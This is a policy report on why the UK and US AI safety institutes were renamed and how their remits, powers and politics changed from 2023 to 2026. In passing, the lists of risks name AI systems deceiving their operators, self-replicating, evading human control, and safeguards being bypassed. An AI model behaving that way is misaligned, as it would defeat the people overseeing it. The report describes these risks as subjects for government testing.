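# The Renaming of the UK and US AI Safety Institutes

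## What were the two institutes set up to do?

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute" (AISI). The UK body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

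### The basic terms

Both bodies work mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. For example, testers might ask a model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and grade how useful the answers would be to a novice.

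Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack, that a person causes with the help of an AI system. Loss of control is harm from a system acting outside its operators' control, which can happen without a human attacker. Content harms come from a system's outputs or its treatment of groups of people, and include bias, misinformation and abusive images.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament at the launch, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. These definitions differ from ordinary use, in which safety often concerns accidents and security concerns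 deliberate attack. At an airport, for example, mechanics who check an engine for cracks work on safety, and guards who screen passengers for weapons work on security.

Under those definitions, a terrorist getting help from a chatbot is a safety problem, although most people would call it a security matter, and a thief copying a company's model is a security problem. The government put both in the institute's scope, so the word "safety" in the original name excluded very little.

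### From taskforce to institute in the UK

The UK institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million, as Computer Weekly reported. In September, ministers told UK Parliament that the money was to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI", a goal as much about using the technology as guarding against it. They renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, before it became an institute.

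They gave risk as the reason for that change. The UK government's taskforce argued in its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that a model approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that a model that becomes better at biology could increase biological ones. It wanted a neutral party to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

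The taskforce's choice of advisers fitted this view of the problem. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security, as well as AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. National security officials were therefore advising the body some 17 months before "security" was added to its name. The taskforce's first partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The taskforce also worked on social harms in this period, bringing in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on the governance of new technology, to develop "social evaluations".

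Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to the chair of a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute and continued its research on risk. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as policy work, although the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as the taskforce made permanent. The government promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided that it could show a continuing need for the money.

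### The UK institute's list of risks

In its founding paper the UK government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was to run evaluations, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. For the early evaluations the paper set out four areas:

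- **Dual-use capabilities.** How far a model could help malicious actors with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation or the acquisition of weapons.
- **Societal impacts.** Psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions.
- **System safety and security.** Whether a system's safeguards hold when testers attack them, and what might make them stronger.
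- **Loss of control.** Whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate on its own or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Bias thus had the same formal rank as weapons. Misinformation appeared twice, as a tool for malicious actors in the first area and as a threat to public trust in the second, so even in 2023 nobody could have cleanly separated "content" from "misuse". The research plans also included a possible project to develop techniques for finding bias in training data. At the launch, the government described risks ranging "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, a description eWeek quoted when the name changed in 2025.

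However, the order of a list is weak evidence of priority, and the paper gave no budget or headcount for any of the four areas. From the beginning, the case for using a state laboratory was also stronger for national security than for societal impacts. Ministers argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because the tests require access to very sensitive knowledge. They made no such claim for societal impacts, where the institute would build on work already under way at outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute. Some of that testing might also wait until after a model's release, when usage data and incident reports would be available.

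In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as research director to lead work on the societal part of its remit. By then the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release.

### The executive order and the US institute

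The American institute grew out of NIST, a standards agency. In January 2023, according to a timeline in one of its presentations (NIST, 2024), NIST issued the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. President Joe Biden gave the agency much more work on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023).

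Biden opened the order with a list of dangers: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. Advancing equity and civil rights was one of its eight guiding principles. The detailed instructions on safety were narrower. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe and secure AI, extend its risk framework to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order's definition of these flaws did include "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

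The compulsory part of the order was narrower again. It applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broad model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
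- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Until officials set a different threshold, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the finished model and the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST finished its guidance, those results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Bias was not on that interim list. The order's principles were broad, but the duties it placed on frontier developers concentrated on risks that most governments would treat as national security matters.

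Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the US institute through NIST to support the department's new responsibilities under the order. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts".

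The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) of the same day divided the work more clearly. The institute would create tools and benchmarks for evaluating and mitigating "dangerous capabilities", and run evaluations of its own. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, transparency, privacy and watermarking AI-generated content (embedding a hard-to-remove mark of its origin). Discrimination was therefore in the remit, but mainly as a subject for guidance, whereas the UK paper included it among the things to measure in the models themselves.

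Vice President Kamala Harris gave the broadest description of AI safety in a speech in London that day (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She acknowledged the threat of AI-designed bioweapons and of cyberattacks on a new scale, but asked whether AI was not also "existential" for an older man who loses his health plan to a faulty algorithm, or for the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety. Harris announced the institute in the same speech, so listeners could reasonably have taken that spectrum to be its job, but the order and the fact sheet gave it a more specific one.

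Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute's strategic vision followed on 21 May 2024. The Department of Commerce summarised its two principles in a release: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The department also claimed in the release that "Safety fosters innovation", so the word "innovation", which was later added to the center's name, was already part of the case for the institute under Biden.

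### Testing without the power to compel

Neither institute could license a model, fine a developer or block a release. The UK government's founding paper described its institute as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for release decisions and ruled out certifying any system as safe. The institute's evaluations were not pass/fail tests. It could tell developers what it had found, advise ministers and regulators, publish research and methods, and give early warning of serious risks.

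Even the testing depended on the companies' consent. Leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, but ministers wrote only that they would "seek" the same for the institute. At Bletchley, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined political leaders in the statement on testing that became the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together, but this did not oblige the companies to hand over their models.

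The US institute worked in much the same way. Its guidance would bind a company only if a regulator with its own powers turned it into a rule. It relied on voluntary agreements with leading AI companies for access to models. In its review of the year after the order, the Department of Commerce listed those agreements among its achievements, along with a consortium of about 280 members and a first completed test of an unreleased model. The two institutes also ran joint tests in 2024. The order's reporting duty was compulsory, but it only required disclosure to the federal government and gave the institute no veto. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. That was before either institute changed its name, so the renamings did not themselves remove any legal power over developers.

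The position in 2026 is similar. In May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and described one of their purposes as "voluntary product improvements". The White House's framework for testing new models' hacking abilities, completed by early August, is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The US government can restrict a model by other means. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described how the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center, which is part of the department, had apparently tested a model days earlier, with little effect on the decision. The article argued that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center, and noted that the UK institute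 also lacks direct regulatory powers.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports* in August 2026. When he set out new plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

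By then, the weakness of relying on consent for access to models was clear. In September the UK institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the announcement did not name them all. When asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

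## Why did the UK replace "Safety" with "Security"?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. He argued that the new name better described the work the institute was already doing. The government also linked the change to economic growth and announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic the same day. Some journalists suspected that ministers also wanted to please the Trump administration, whose vice president had dismissed the subject of AI safety in Paris three days earlier.

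### The announcement in four texts

Journalists learned of the change a few hours before the speech, from the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and closer ties to defence and cybersecurity bodies. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which several headlines mentioned.

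In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also argued that the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He cited the institute's own tests to show why the work was urgent. In 2024, AI models had for the first time reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined.

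Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (anyone can download and run them) or closed. Britain would share the results with its allies but would not discuss them publicly. He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, and earlier in the speech he had cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. He probably had Chinese models in mind, although he named no country when he gave the instruction. He promised companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

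The press release and the speech differed most on loss of control, which only the speech mentioned. In Munich, Kyle described it as part of the institute's research and warned that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks), would be "catastrophic".

Some of the first news stories therefore got this point wrong. Before the speech, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* went further and reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI". The speech contradicts both, as does the AI Security Institute's April 2025 job advert *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist*, which included loss of control among "risks with security implications".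 The advert still described the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems".

Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) claimed in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". He also told MPs that his department dealt with bias through other work. This included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of tackling bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

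On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Most of the letter repeated the earlier texts, but Kyle described the institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the research arm of the Ministry of Defence) as something already happening. The press release and the speech had both put it in the future. The four texts also vary in how they exclude bias:

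| Text | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of control | Defence laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | No mention | "will also partner" |
| Kyle, speech, 14 February | Its scientists "are not looking into" free speech or "deciding what counts as bias" | "catastrophic" | "will collaborate" |
| Kyle, written statement, 24 February | Its work "doesn't centre on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | "will partner" |
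| Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | Same warning as the statement | Staff already "collaborate closely" |

"Will not focus" suggests a decision about the future, while "are not looking into" describes an existing situation. The government was just as inconsistent about national security. In the press release, it announced that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the UK's approach to AI from that day, but in the later written statement, it said national security "will continue to be a driving principle".

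Kyle explained the change most plainly in an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN. He said he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and he cited tests of new models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. If he was right, the institute's work had moved away from its name well before the renaming in February 2025. Kyle had been technology secretary for about seven months by then, so he could speak from experience about the institute's recent work but not about its first months under the previous government.

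### The criminal misuse team and the security partners

Several of the security partnerships were older than they sounded. National security officials had advised the institute's predecessor since 2023, and Kyle's letter shows that the defence laboratory was already involved by late February 2025. The government also promised that the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. None of the four texts gives a budget, staff numbers or a list of projects for any of these partnerships.

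The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition, and Kyle cited fraud and child sexual abuse as reasons for it. In one fraud, attackers used live deepfake video to impersonate bank officials on a call and stole $25 million. He also said the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, had seen reports of AI-generated material quadruple in a year. Earlier that month, the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images, and the new team would look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology.

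Kyle said he was launching the team "today", but the institute took months to staff it. It was advertising for a research scientist in April, and in July UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that it was looking for someone to lead the work. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, a recruitment blog post, describes the team's plans. Researchers first identify the stages of a crime where AI could make the most difference, for example by helping offenders reach many more targets, and then test whether models provide that help. Some tests cover realistic audio, video and images, which criminals can use for impersonation. The team also looks for signs of misuse in anonymised records of AI use, and asks experts to pose as criminals and try to get useful help from a model. The results are meant to help the government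 decide what developers, companies or the police could do in response.

Crime research has stayed on the institute's agenda. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd of Effra, 2025), a ministerial answer from October 2025, listed criminal misuse as a serious risk alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, and autonomous systems. A later job advert from the institute included help with crime among the research topics of its Societal Resilience team, which also studies trust in information and psychological wellbeing. The advert shows that the institute could treat crime as a societal problem as well as a security one, though it does not show that the original team closed.

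The institute therefore never withdrew from content harms altogether, because AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is both a content harm and a crime. News organisations drew opposite conclusions about the institute's remit from the same press release. The headline of McKeon (2025), *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, described a narrower institute, while MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role". Both were partly right, because the government had added work on crime and ruled out a focus on bias in the same announcement.

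### "The work won't change"

The press release contains three claims that are hard to reconcile. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Yet the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

These claims are consistent if bias was never a main priority, since an institute that works mostly on weapons and cyberattacks can rule out a focus on bias without changing much. The institute's early advisers and testing plans support Hogarth's description of its priorities. Excluding free speech may not have changed the institute's work either. Its founding paper covered disinformation and trust in institutions, but did not give it the job of deciding what people should be allowed to say.

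Bias is harder to explain away, because dropping it could mean giving up work the institute had already begun. The founding paper had made bias a subject for evaluation. According to Meyer, the institute had invited applications for grants to research how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it. McKeon reported that the institute's remit still covered AI's wider effects on society at the time of the announcement.

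Kyle's own speech also contradicts his promise, because a new team and an instruction to test models from every country are both changes. The same sentence that made the promise also described a "renewed focus". Taken literally, the three claims cannot all be true, but they can be on the most generous reading, which is that he meant the core programme of testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The written statement has the most defensible wording, since work that "doesn't centre on" bias may still include some. Finding out how much the institute had been doing on bias, and what became of that work, requires looking at its projects rather than the wording of these claims.

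### Washington and the Paris summit

The theory that Britain renamed the institute to please Washington rests largely on the events of one week. On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech there by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described this as a rebuke to Europe.

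That day the UK and the US declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which had 60 signatories, including China. Kyle renamed the institute three days later. Meyer concluded that the new mission "appears to be" part of a British strategy of aligning closely with President Donald Trump.

The timing is more suggestive because Vance's speech also covered bias and free speech, the two subjects that the UK government disclaimed that Friday. He promised that American AI would be "free from ideological bias" and that the US would "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech", according to AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The overlap could be deliberate, but Vance and Kyle used the word "bias" differently. Vance meant political slant in AI systems, while Kyle paired bias with discrimination, which in British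 policy usually means unfair treatment of groups such as women or ethnic minorities.

British officials denied that the UK was following the US, but they were discussing its refusal to sign the AI declaration, not the institute. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. A day later, Sky News asked minister Alex Norris whether the government had sided with the new US administration. He answered that it made decisions "based on what's best for the British people", LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* reported.

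The government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with hard questions about national security. Five months later, a minister used almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She also pointed out that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

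The US had different complaints. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* carried reports that American officials had objected to the wording, said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", before the UK declined to sign. The Law Gazette said the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain seemed to find the text too vague while Vance was attacking regulation. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons suspected that the British refusal might be "more about rhetoric and signals" to the market and trade partners than a major change in policy. This is plausible, but the lawyers had no inside account of the decision.

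Kyle himself connected Paris with the institute in the ITN interview. He complained that the main declaration had not "taken care of" national security, and in the same answer he described the institute's testing as an area where Britain was leading. This is direct evidence that the same concern lay behind both decisions, though it does not show that the concern came from Washington.

The best evidence of American influence on British AI policy at the time concerns a delayed AI bill rather than the renaming. The Labour government had promised a law requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for testing. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian in February that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. Onwurah's committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether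 the missing bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told The Guardian that it still intended to legislate, and did not mention the US. Jackson treated the renaming as a further sign that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with the US, but none of the sources she quoted made that claim about the name.

The dates also make it unlikely that Vance's speech itself caused the change. Kyle signed an agreement with Anthropic that already used the new name on 13 February, two days after Vance spoke, and arranging a joint team with the Home Office would normally take longer than that. Ministers could still have been anticipating what Washington wanted, because Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order. If so, Kyle did not follow the American position very closely. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua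 Bengio, and devoted a passage of his speech to the danger of losing control of AI.

The new name later proved convenient for relations with Washington. After the US renamed its own institute, the two governments signed the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, giving their testing bodies a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", a phrase into which "safety" would have fitted less easily. This later benefit is weak evidence that the UK chose the name for that reason. Alignment with the US may well have influenced the wording, especially the decision to disclaim work on bias and free speech so prominently, but no public document or named official has confirmed it.

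### The growth agenda

Growth is a far better documented motive, because the government stated it openly. The press release's title includes the phrase "unleash growth", and Kyle described the changes as "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". A month earlier, ministers had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build up the British AI industry and use AI in public services. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had also written to his ministers asking them to make AI adoption and growth a top priority.

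In Munich, Kyle argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only if someone deals with the risks, so a body that studies those risks helps the economy. This is a good argument for having an institute, but it does not explain the new name, because businesses need safe AI at least as much as secure AI. Ministers had made a similar case for the taskforce in 2023, when they wanted Britain to adopt "safe AI".

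The growth theory explains the name only if "safety" had come to suggest regulation and caution while "security" had not. Kyle came close to saying this when he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that testing would not block innovation, but he never criticised the word "safety" itself. Computing made the connection in its commentary, which described a government ready to pursue AI "unburdened by those pesky ethics" and took the message to be that safety could not come at the expense of progress.

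A year later, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell raised the same suspicion in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). He accused the government of having "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting its language from safety to growth. He also asked whether safety rules would be exempt from changes under the AI growth lab, a planned scheme in which the government could modify regulations so that companies can try out new products. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, promised robust safeguards for safety and fundamental rights in the lab but did not respond to his point about the name.

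Ministers still talk about safety. In late 2026, when the institute was still called the AI Security Institute, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international compact on "AI safety" and offered other countries the institute's help in ensuring that frontier models are safe, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The government announced the new name and its agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the same press release. Computer Weekly covered both under the headline *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. The timing might suggest that Britain softened its approach to safety in return for Anthropic's cooperation.

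The text of the agreement gives little support to that idea. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed to explore work on scientific research, supply chains, support for start-ups, and data on how people use AI across the economy. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. One paragraph concerns the institute and commits the two sides to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not narrow what the institute may study or make cooperation depend on the new name.

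The deal also came from a different part of the government, the new Sovereign AI unit. It was the unit's first agreement, and the government was already planning others like it. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July without any change to the institute. The most likely explanation for the shared date is that ministers wanted to present security and growth as parts of one policy.

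The agreement raises a separate question about independence, because the department that tested Anthropic's models was now also exploring how to use them in public services. The department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, beginning with advice for people looking for work.

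## How did the US institute become a center for standards and innovation?

The executive order behind the US institute was revoked in January 2025, its director left in February, and it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with censorship and regulation, but the institute already had most of the functions he gave the center. He mainly added the assessment of foreign AI systems and a duty to resist foreign regulation.

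### The revoked order and the director's departure

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other presidential actions. The reasons he gave at the start of the list concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but not AI.

This did not close the institute. Biden had later given it fuller instructions in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued on 24 October 2024. The memorandum was not among the 78 actions, so those instructions remained in force for the moment, but Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

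Three days later, Trump replaced the AI order with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy. Trump did not name the institute, but the review could cover it because the Commerce Department had created it to support Biden's order.

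Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. She had overseen the agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. As an economic policy aide to Biden, Kelly had helped write the revoked order (Whitford, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, 2025), which made her an unlikely choice to lead the institute under Trump. In her farewell post she called its mission "vital to the future of AI innovation", an argument that might have appealed to the new administration.

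### A draft name that kept "safety"

The administration took another four months to announce its plans. In that time the institute narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The administration left the institute out of the Paris summit where Vance spoke, and proposed a smaller budget for NIST. Biden's memorandum had given the institute until late April to try to test at least two frontier models before their release and to publish new guidance for developers.

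On 29 May, Axios published a story whose headline gave the name that two people familiar with the matter expected the institute to receive within days. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work. Five days later, Lutnick announced a name without the words "Safety" or "Leadership".

The story relies on anonymous sources, and a draft can change for trivial reasons. But if the story is accurate, some officials were still willing to keep the word "safety" more than three months after Vance dismissed the subject in Paris. Removing the word was therefore probably a late decision, not one already settled when Trump took office. No one has publicly explained who made it or why.

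The draft is also evidence about whether the mission changed along with the name. Most of the functions Lutnick published fit the description "largely the same", so the announcement's text may have changed less than its title in those five days. His instruction to resist foreign regulation fits poorly, so either officials added it late or the source did not think it important enough to mention.

Lawmakers had already left "safety" out of the title of a similar proposal. In 2024 the House of Representatives' science committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a bill to authorise a similar center for evaluating AI systems, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing by the committee's staff for a hearing. Leaving the word out of a title therefore did not necessarily mean opposing government testing.

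### Lutnick's list of functions

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on 3 June, gives the fullest account of the new center. The word "safety" appears there only as part of the institute's old name. The table compares the center's functions with those the institute had in 2024, mostly under Biden's memorandum.

| Function in June 2025 | The institute's remit in 2024 | Change |
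|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for the AI industry | The same role | Inherited |
| Guidelines on AI security, and help with voluntary standards | Guidance on safety, security and trustworthiness, including societal risks | Reworded and narrower |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Voluntary testing, with agreements already in place with OpenAI and Anthropic | Inherited |
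| Unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" | Unclassified evaluations of the same three named risks, plus system autonomy and risks to rights | Reworded and narrower |
| Assessment of US and rival AI, foreign adoption and international competition | General capability benchmarks, with no task of comparing countries | New |
| Search for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No such task among its testing duties | New |
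| Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Joint work with the same parts of government | Inherited |
| Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US "dominance" of standards | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | New |

Lutnick's staff followed the earlier remit closely in describing the institute's role as a contact for industry. Biden had made the institute the "primary" point of contact for private developers, and a White House fact sheet from October 2024, preserved by the American Presidency Project, called it industry's "primary port of contact". Lutnick used almost the same phrase, but he changed the purpose of the contact from arranging tests of "safety, security, and trustworthiness" to arranging testing and research on "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial AI.

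Lutnick's list of risks also resembles Biden's, which named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. Lutnick kept the first three in the same order and dropped the fourth. System autonomy is the risk that a model might carry out harmful actions by itself, which in Biden's memorandum included automating the development of other dangerous models. Of the things Lutnick left out, it is the closest to loss of control, which Kyle had kept in the UK institute's work.

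The center could still test for risks that Lutnick did not list. He introduced his three risks with "such as", which left room for others if the center considered them "demonstrable", a word he did not define. In ordinary use, it separates risks that someone can show in a test from those that remain speculative. But a laboratory can test whether a model copies itself or evades its operators, just as it can test whether a model helps an attacker write malicious code. The word probably put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to study a risk outside the list.

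In his June list, Lutnick also dropped the civil rights part of the remit. Biden had told the institute that its voluntary tests should, where appropriate, cover privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression. He had also asked for guidance on people using models to harass or impersonate others. Lutnick did not repeat Biden's demand for a yearly report to the president on the institute's findings, or the rule that other agencies must share their test results with it within 30 days, though those duties may have continued under the memorandum.

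The two new functions on foreign AI changed the center's role in government. Biden had asked the institute to measure what models could do in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and the White House memorandum left intelligence about foreign competitors mainly to other agencies. Lutnick asked the center to compare American systems with those of adversaries, report on who was adopting foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden features that let someone bypass a system's security or change its behaviour). The center might use similar testing methods, but some of its results would now be about competition between countries as well as the dangers of a particular model.

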